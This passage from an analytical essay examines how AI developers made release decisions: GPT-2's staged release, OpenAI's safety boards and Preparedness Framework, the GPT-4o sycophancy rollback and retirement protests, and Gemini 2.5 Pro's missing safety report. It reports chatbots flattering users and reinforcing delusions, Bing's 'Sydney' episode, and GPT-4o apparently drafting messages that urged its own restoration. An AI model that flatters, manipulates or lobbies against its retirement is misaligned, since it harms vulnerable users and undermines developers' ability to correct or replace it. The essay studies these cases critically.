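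Neither OpenAI nor Shlegeris had any formal power over Leahy, and by his account they used none, so this is the clearest case of persuasion in the affair. But he gave up little, because his copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest GPT-2, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that quotes him at length. One commenter argued that Leahy had listened because people he looked up to had treated him with respect. The poster replied that talking with OpenAI, the more prestigious of the two parties, had not changed Leahy's decision.

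### Copies that worked

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published a working copy of the full-size model in *OpenGPT-2*. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to reproduce. The project used about $500,000 worth of free computing power, most of it wasted, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could reproduce the model for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that users could steer more easily.

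Google had supplied the computing power for Leahy and the Brown team. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted to show off its own AI chips, which at the time made it much easier to train a model like GPT-2. Google's interest in selling computing power was thus undermining OpenAI's staged release.

Other companies went along with OpenAI. Hugging Face, then a chatbot company, said it would not publish a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought people were exaggerating the danger but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect. Nvidia trained a model five times the size of GPT-2 and kept the weights private, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity.

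### What moved the decision

Criticism alone seems to have had little effect. Researchers objected loudly in February, but OpenAI did not release another version until May. Its partnerships partly met the complaint about access, but OpenAI set the terms. It listed outside experts' views among the factors behind the May release, but did not say that any particular objection had changed its mind.

The lack of visible misuse gave OpenAI a reason to continue, but it was weak evidence. OpenAI could see only part of what people were doing, and most people didn't yet have a full-size model to misuse.

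Replication probably mattered more. OpenAI cited other groups' abilities when it released the May version, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to the final release. But the Brown copy cannot explain the plan to release the full model, because OpenAI had said two days before the copy appeared that it expected to do so within a few months. Once the copy was public, withholding the original protected very little. OpenAI still waited until 5 November (Synced, 2019), explaining that it wanted to complete a full test of the process.

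Replication was an argument for release, because keeping a model secret has little benefit if anyone can download an equivalent one. It also took away the developer's control over who could get the technology. The record doesn't let us separate these two effects.

### The dispute of March 2025

In a 2025 post on its approach to safety, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as a product of outdated thinking. It argued that people who expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden leap had reason to practise by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". The company now expected gradual progress and favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, watching how people use them and improving the safeguards.

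Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused his former employer of rewriting history. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) quotes him as saying that the 2019 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He said that none of the caution rested on the idea of a sudden leap. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

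The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage, who was defending his own work. They discuss spam and disinformation and predict that these problems will grow as models improve. But OpenAI was right that GPT-2 was partly practice for later systems. Brundage's "100%" is also an overstatement, because the company announced no further steps in February.

How people judge the GPT-2 delay affects who has the burden of proof in later release disputes. If they see it as a response to a false alarm, researchers who ask for a delay will first have to show strong evidence of danger. Brundage feared such a rule, under which the company would "just keep shipping" unless somebody could prove imminent harm. If people see the delay as a sensible precaution, the company has to explain why it can't wait.

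The absence of known misuse in 2019 does not show whether the precaution was needed, because either a harmless model or a successful precaution could explain it. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes a third interpretation from Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic. Clark compared the decision to a trade in which an investor is right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison notes that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

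The burden should also depend on the kind of release. Needless caution delays use by some months, but nobody can recall published weights, so caution was more justified for GPT-2 than for a model its developer can switch off. Iterative deployment suits hosted models better, but Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that it works best when each release differs little from the last. A developer that relies on it should therefore have to show that its next release is a small step.

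On the five questions, the GPT-2 release does well on openness and less well on constraint. OpenAI set no criteria before its first decision, and the factors it listed in May had no thresholds. It published its reasons in unusual detail, and researchers could respond in several ways, though few could test the full model. Their responses could have changed the outcome, since OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings or misuse of the latest version might alter its plan, but neither did. The case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have followed the procedure if doing so had required a serious sacrifice. The company put up with months of criticism, but it had no product or large revenue at stake.

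## OpenAI's safety boards, 2022 to 2025: vetoes on paper and launches in practice

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it had little revenue to lose. By 2022 its partner Microsoft had invested at least a billion dollars and wanted to build OpenAI's models into its search engine and office software. Over the next three years, OpenAI came under several committees and boards that could, on paper, stop a launch. Much of what the public knows about how they used that power comes from unnamed employees, people who fell out with the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a competitor's lawsuit.

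### A test in India

The first of these bodies was the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft ran jointly. In a document for the British government's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. It also said that the board's procedures dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through them.

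OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it publicly in March 2023. During those months, Microsoft was testing a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on members of the public in India. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates the test to November 2022 and reports that the chatbot already misbehaved in ways that became notorious after its wider launch in February 2023. That month, the chatbot called itself Sydney and declared its love for a New York Times columnist, which led Microsoft and OpenAI to reassure the public, according to Fortune (2023).

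Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told the New York Times that June that Microsoft had started the Indian test without the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of it through reports of the chatbot's strange behaviour and then did nothing to stop the wider launch. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the newspaper published its article, Microsoft acknowledged that it had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's prior review. Kokotajlo had been repeating what colleagues told him, and Microsoft's correction confirms his main point but not his account of the board's reaction.

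*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then one of the directors, later found that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the unapproved test in India. Hagey relied on accounts from insiders, several of whom had taken sides in the dispute that followed.

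If the account is right, the safety board did not approve everything it reviewed, but Microsoft could begin a test without asking it, and OpenAI's directors could be misinformed about what it had approved. OpenAI also had limited influence over Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to go slowly with the Bing chatbot, according to an agency summary in Lokmat Times. Microsoft launched it anyway. Within days of the Sydney episode, bad publicity led Microsoft to limit conversations to five turns, a safeguard that no reviewer had required before the launch.

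### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had much more power than the safety board because they could dismiss the chief executive. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors were supposed to put the mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, three of the six directors in November 2023 were OpenAI employees (Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever), and three were independent (Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the website Quora). On 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

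Toner gave a fuller explanation the following May, saying the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman* reports that she also accused Altman of giving them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Directors can't use a veto if they don't know that a launch is planned or whether anyone has checked the product's safety.

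More evidence emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move towards profit went to trial. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had incorrectly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Musk's lawyer made what appears to be the same accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 from November 2023. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a law professor and expert witness for Musk, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that the lawyer could prove his facts. Shivon Zilis, a former director who has children with Musk, also testified about the board's concern over the ChatGPT launch,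 according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

Altman has said he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection. In his defence, ChatGPT was a new way to use a type of model that OpenAI had already been selling to programmers for months, and few people inside the company expected it to attract much attention. Altman told the court that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the case was about OpenAI's change into a profit-seeking business, so the verdict does not show who was right about the safety reviews.

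The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new directors, concluded in March 2024 that a loss of trust had led to it, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The finding counts against the popular story that the directors were trying to stop a dangerous product. It is compatible with Toner's complaint that she could not rely on what Altman told her about safety, however risky any particular model was.

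Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Investors also pressed for his return, and the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. In Elster's terms this was bargaining, because the staff could work elsewhere and without them the directors would have controlled very little. The directors had also given the staff almost nothing to argue about, since their public statement accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving a single example. An employee who might have cared about a skipped safety review had no way to learn of one. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

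### The Preparedness Framework

On 18 December 2023, less than a month after Altman's return, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. A dedicated team would rate each new model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, and the company would release only models that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. The Safety Advisory Group advised the company's leaders, as it does under the 2025 version, and the directors could reverse the leaders' decisions.

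The advisory group had to send its reports to the leaders and the directors at the same time. This removed one of the weaknesses Toner later described, the directors' dependence on the chief executive to tell them what the reviewers had found. But a launch would still go ahead unless somebody stopped it. The advisory group had no power to do that, and any director considering it would remember what had happened the last time the board overruled Altman.

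### One week to test GPT-4o

The first big launch under the framework was GPT-4o, a model that could handle speech and images as well as text. OpenAI announced it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the work, that leaders had set a May launch date and that the safety team had felt pressed to hurry. The tests for catastrophic risks took place in a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. One unnamed employee said, "We basically failed at the process."

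A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The company said it had tested the model extensively, both internally and externally, and had held back some of the model's audio and video features for further safety work. A member of the preparedness team, also unnamed, defended the result to the newspaper. He said a week had been enough to finish the tests because his team had rehearsed them and booked human evaluators in advance. He conceded that the schedule had been squeezed and said the team had resolved not to work that way again.

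By his account, he had seen in April that time would be short and had agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already examined. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. The plan was a real safeguard, because a bad result could have changed which model customers received. But a bad result was much less likely to change the launch date, since OpenAI shortened testing when it conflicted with that date.

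The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the project, that a later analysis had found GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, one of the framework's four areas of risk. OpenAI's system card, however, rates the model medium for persuasion and low in the other three areas, so the framework permitted the release. OpenAI published the card on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch, and outsiders could not examine the ratings before then.

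OpenAI could delay a release when it chose to. In June it postponed GPT-4o's new voice feature by a month, partly to improve how well the model recognised and refused certain content. The company announced the delay as its own decision and did not attribute it to the advisory group or the directors.

### Resignations and the right to warn

Sutskever's departure became public the day after the GPT-4o launch. Jan Leike resigned the same week. The two had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the promise. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the team's remaining members to other groups. An OpenAI representative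 told the Washington Post that the preparedness team had the full support of top executives.

The resignations are better evidence about how much influence Leike thought he had than about GPT-4o. He ran one of the company's main safety teams, concluded that he could achieve more elsewhere, and joined Anthropic later that month. He did not say that GPT-4o was unsafe, and the resignations are weak evidence about that model.

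Former employees had a strong reason to keep quiet about such disputes. OpenAI's exit agreements banned them from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he was prepared to give up his equity, which he put at about 85% of his family's wealth. In May 2024 the news site Vox published details of the agreements, and publicity again produced a quick change that private objections had not. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause about shares, and within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce these terms.

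On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter entitled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo signed it, as did several people who withheld their names. They argued that AI companies knew far more about the risks of their systems than outsiders did and had financial reasons to avoid oversight. Existing protection for whistleblowers was little help, because it mostly covered illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet illegal. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

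- Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that an employee had earned.
- Employees could raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Current and former employees could discuss such risks publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

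The signatories wanted to be able to give their reasons to someone outside the chain of command, but they did not ask for a vote on launches. Their request closely matches the third of the five questions. The last principle was the hardest for companies to accept because it would let an employee decide when the internal channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important, and it pointed to its existing anonymous hotline. Legislators later wrote some of these protections into law.

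### A committee that can delay

OpenAI's directors set up a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after the resignations began. The timing suggests they were responding to the criticism, though no public document says so. Altman was one of the committee's first members. In September the directors removed him from the committee, made Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, its chairman, and gave it the authority to delay releases. Company leaders would brief the committee on the tests for each major model. OpenAI said the committee had already reviewed the safety results for o1, a model the company had released that month.

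In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that better automated tests had sped up the work. That may well be true of many tests, but one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

The company revised its Preparedness Framework the same month.

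| | December 2023 version | April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that can trigger safeguards | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; AI that acts without human control | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI that speeds up AI research |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Rule for release | Medium or lower after safeguards | A High model needs sufficient safeguards first |
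| Who decides | Leaders, on the advisory group's recommendation; directors may reverse | The same, with the Safety and Security Committee overseeing the process |
| If a rival takes more risk | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

The list no longer included persuasion, the only area in which OpenAI had rated GPT-4o above low risk. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its rules for users and for the models' behaviour.

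The provision about rivals attracted the most criticism. Before loosening its requirements, OpenAI has to confirm that the level of risk in the world has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The argument for such a rule, as in the worked example, is that only the harm a release adds should count. The objection is that OpenAI itself decides whether every condition is met, usually when a competitor is taking its customers. If several companies adopt the same rule, one careless launch could loosen the standards of all of them. The strongest check is the duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, because it gives critics something specific to answer. OpenAI announced no adjustment in 2025.

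### The attorneys general's conditions

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Investors had made some of their funding conditional on the change. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have sued to block the change. They used that power to demand conditions, and Not For Private Gain counts 20 of them.

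Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, the Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit, which keeps control of the new corporation. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chairman sits on the nonprofit's board, not the corporation's, but may attend the corporation's board meetings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), published the next day, adds that the state's attorney general will receive advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

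These conditions strengthened the committee in two ways. In 2024, OpenAI's directors had given it the power to delay launches, and they could have taken that power away. Now they would have to answer to two state governments if they did. The committee also no longer has to show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it could act on a fault that the framework doesn't cover, such as GPT-4o's flattery of its users in 2025. The attorneys general got both changes because OpenAI needed something from them, not because of a better argument about safety.

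Critics doubt that the committee can use its powers. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by campaigners a year later, describes it as existing "on paper" and reports the concern that a few part-time directors can't supervise a company of OpenAI's size. By then, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the corporation's board, so most of the people responsible for the mission were also responsible to investors. The campaigners had opposed the arrangement from the start, but the number of shared directors is easy to check.

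### Has the committee ever delayed a release?

No public record from 2022 to 2025 shows the Deployment Safety Board, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee delaying a release. In November 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that his committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, citing confidentiality. When Altman announced the July 2025 delay of OpenAI's downloadable models, he did not attribute the delay to the committee.

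A veto can influence decisions even if it is never used. Engineers who expect a strict review may fix problems before the reviewers see them, and executives may drop a plan they know the committee would reject. There is some evidence that the framework had this kind of effect. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks on the web, as High for biological risk, although it had no definite proof that the system crossed the threshold. It added the safeguards the framework required for that level and launched the agent on time.

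An effective veto should still visibly delay some launches when tests run late, and a company should occasionally have to announce a delay it would rather have avoided. GPT-4o, the best-documented launch of the period, was not pushed back to allow more testing. Confidentiality makes later launches harder to judge, but it is a poor reason not to say that a launch was delayed, since disclosing the delay would not help an attacker.

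OpenAI improved on the first of the five questions, whether criteria were set beforehand. The Preparedness Framework published its levels, whereas the thresholds that triggered the Deployment Safety Board's reviews had not been public. The framework still left room for dispute. In February 2026 the watchdog group Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI denied any breach. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release, according to Fortune (2026).

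OpenAI published its reasons unevenly and often too late for anyone to use them. The Deployment Safety Board published no decisions, and the GPT-4o system card appeared after millions of people had used the model. The people affected had few ways to object. Users in India did not know that a review was missing. Employees could complain internally, but until May 2024 those who left risked their savings if they complained in public.

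Objections could change parts of a release, but none is known to have moved the date of a major launch. Safety staff secured a fallback version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI postponed the model's voice feature. Public embarrassment was more effective than internal objection in the cases of the Bing chatbot and the exit agreements.

The last question is whether the procedure bound the decider when following it was against the decider's interests. In the Indian test it clearly did not, as Microsoft did not wait for approval and no public penalty followed. For the Safety and Security Committee, this had not been tested by the end of 2025. From October 2025 an attorney general could try to enforce the committee's decisions, but only if OpenAI refused to follow one.

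## GPT-4o in 2025: an update rolled back and a withdrawal reversed

Two of OpenAI's most public release disputes in 2025 were about a chatbot's personality rather than the catastrophic risks that OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework to address. Both concerned GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update that caused the model to flatter users, then withdrew the update within days. In August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice, then brought it back for paying customers.

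### The checks before the April update

OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, mainly to change its personality and make it more helpful. After the April update failed, the company described its launch process in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each candidate went through four kinds of check:

- Automated tests measured its skill at maths, coding and conversation, along with its personality.
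- Safety tests looked mainly for answers that a malicious user could exploit, and also covered questions about suicide and health. A bad result could block the launch. OpenAI measured faults such as deception too, but mostly to track progress.
- Experienced staff spent time talking with the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".
- A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one.

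None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, although OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, the Model Spec, discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some unnamed.

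The flattery came from training. OpenAI has a model write many answers and adjusts it to favour those that score well on a mixture of signals, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the mixture. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

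The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the update. Four employees told the Times that these users were also more likely to come back every day. But some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. The accounts differ on how clearly the testers objected, but in both, OpenAI knew of their unease and launched the update anyway.

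One argument for launching was that if testers' vague unease could outweigh every measurement, the taste of a few people would decide what hundreds of millions use. Another was that OpenAI could undo the update, which would have been impossible if it had released the model's weights for download. But the company ran vibe checks to catch problems that its other tests might miss, and it had no measurement of flattery to weigh against the testers' judgement.

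### Why the comparison test missed the harm

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some of its users to the old version or the new one and compares the two groups' averages. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the update. OpenAI compared ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. These comparisons are a good way to find out which version people prefer, but flattery harms people by pleasing them, so it raised the new version's score.

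OpenAI had also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to test it, so a model that had learned to win approval without deserving it would do well in both training and testing.

Rare harm is also hard to see in an average. Suppose 100,000 people try each version of a chatbot. On a typical day, 50,000 users of the old version return and 52,000 users of the new one do, so the new version scores higher. Now suppose the new version also reinforces the delusions of 70 people, who return every day and so count as successes. Even if all 70 stopped using the chatbot, the figure would fall only to 51,930. Those 70 people are 0.07% of the group. OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in the same share of ChatGPT users, though that figure does not show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed.

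Short tests can miss effects that take time to appear. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use chatbots more, but even then, frequent use is poor evidence that the product is helping them.

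A direct test for flattery is fairly easy to design. Testers could show the model good and bad business plans, claim each as their own, and check whether the praise varies with the plan's quality.

### Ridicule and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Altman announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

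The company called its decision to launch "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even small changes with their known limitations. Its most important promise was to treat faults in behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' objection in April could have stopped the update.

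The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", welcomed the detail of the longer one. Developers rarely publish objections that they overruled, and outsiders could compare OpenAI's account with what employees later told reporters.

The rollback restored the March version of GPT-4o, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman conceded had been too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases show why flattery was a safety question as well as an irritation, though they do not prove that the chatbot caused the crises, and the April update was live too briefly to explain most of them.

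### GPT-4o disappears from ChatGPT

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, although programmers could still use the old models through the API. OpenAI gave no notice period, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Anthropic had kept its Claude 3 models available for two months after announcing their retirement that spring, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

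OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with a system that would choose one for each question. Many people had never tried the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Altman, quoted by Willison, said that after the change the share of free users who used these models each day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. But the switching system broke for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was.

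Complaints filled a question-and-answer session Altman held on Reddit. About a day after the launch, he told users that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August all paying users could select it. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts on X from those days, written by only 381 accounts. About 13% of the posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work. One person called losing a creative partner without notice "a huge blow to business". About 27% expressed attachment, often as grief for a friend or for a source of comfort in depression. Some people expressed both dependence and attachment.

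Others argued about choice, with paying customers saying they had a right to pick their tools or, as one put it, "to pick who I talk to". Of the 31 posts that described the change in the most coercive terms, such as "forced" or "imposed", about half also made claims about rights, compared with 15% of the rest. The group is small, and this pattern in language doesn't establish what caused the protest.

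### Dependence as a reason for and against withdrawal

Days before launching GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence. In October, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. By restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI gave some vulnerable people back a model that was more dangerous for them than GPT-5.

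*Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)* relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the protest has the same defect as the A/B test, because both measure how much people like a model rather than whether it is good for them. In posts reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking him to restore it.

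These grounds are not enough to dismiss the users. A novelist who has built a working method around one model has a complaint unrelated to delusion, and someone who asks a chatbot to draft a protest may still mean every word. Dependence is also a reason against sudden withdrawal. Casey Fiesler, a technology scholar cited by Willison, thought ChatGPT should be more careful with personal advice, but also that removing it without warning could hurt people who already relied on it. A notice period with extra safeguards would have addressed much of both concerns.

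*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2025 ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. This protected people in distress, but it also took GPT-4o away in the conversations for which many users had wanted it back.

### The retirement that stood

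On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered more warmth, better support for creative work and a choice of personalities, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company had restored the model only for paying customers, so a share of all users would understate its popularity among those customers. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 800,000 people.

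Fifteen days hardly counts as plenty of notice. Platformer had argued in August that people deserved at least several months, except where a model posed a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI also gave no safety reason in the announcement, although roon had publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in November and hoped it would die soon. If worries about dependence contributed to the decision, users had no chance to respond to them.

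The protest was larger this time, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement in February. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the retirement. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked for continued access. These figures are approximate because Wu used a language model to sort the posts and has not finished checking its accuracy. Many of the posts objected to how the company made its decisions, and restoring the model would not have settled that complaint.

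### Reasons or pressure

In April, the testers and the public objected to much the same fault. Public ridicule embarrassed OpenAI, but it also added evidence, because "it praised a soggy cereal cafe" is easier to assess than "it feels off". Either the embarrassment or the evidence could have prompted the reversal. OpenAI returned to a March version that was also too flattering, which suggests that it had not fully accepted the argument about harm, although it may have thought that version much less risky.

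The August protest moved OpenAI by its size. The company had assumed that people would be content to let it choose their model, and thousands of complaints gave it reason to think otherwise. Altman accepted this when he wrote that suddenly removing models people relied on for work had been a mistake. Paying customers could also cancel, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* connects the reversal with cancellations in its title. Free users had lost the same model and could make the same arguments about work and attachment, but they did not get it back. Bargaining power explains that difference, and the cost of running an extra model for people who pay nothing may also explain it.

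By February, the users' case was weaker because OpenAI had made its newer models warmer, and they had less leverage because most users had moved to those models. Since both had changed, the failure of the second protest does not show whether the users' case or their leverage had mattered in August.

| Question | April update | Withdrawal of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Were criteria set beforehand? | For misuse, but not for flattery | Not in August. OpenAI then said it would watch usage, without naming a threshold |
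| Were reasons published? | In detail, but only after the rollback | Briefly in August, more fully in January, with no mention of safety |
| Could those affected answer? | Testers before the launch, most users only after it | After the removal in August, and for 15 days before the retirement |
| Could the answer change the decision? | Yes, once the public joined in | Yes in August, for paying users. No sign of it in February |
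| Did the procedure bind the decider when that was costly? | No rule required OpenAI to heed the testers | Barely, since the promised notice lasted 15 days |

OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour matters most when users like the behaviour. The release of GPT-5 is partial evidence that the company would accept displeasing some customers, because the model flattered people less and some disliked it for that. In October, however, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

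## Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025: a missing safety report and the move from promises to law

Outsiders could judge OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o partly because the company described the tests it had run. Google, by contrast, released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card or any other account of its safety tests. Google said the model beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". That week the newsletter Transformer pointed out that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety".

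Critics complained that nobody outside Google could tell whether the model was dangerous, though nobody had shown that it was. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models were close to being able to help people make biological weapons, and Gemini was supposedly better than those models. Transformer argued that when companies regulate themselves, published reports are the only way to check whether they behave sensibly.

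### What Google had promised

Google had made voluntary promises about such reports several times. It accepted one set at a White House meeting in July 2023, recorded in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and another at the Seoul summit in May 2024, set out in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The table compares the wording of these promises with what Google did.

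| Promise | Google's conduct |
|---|---|
| White House: "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" | Published a first report 22 days after the release |
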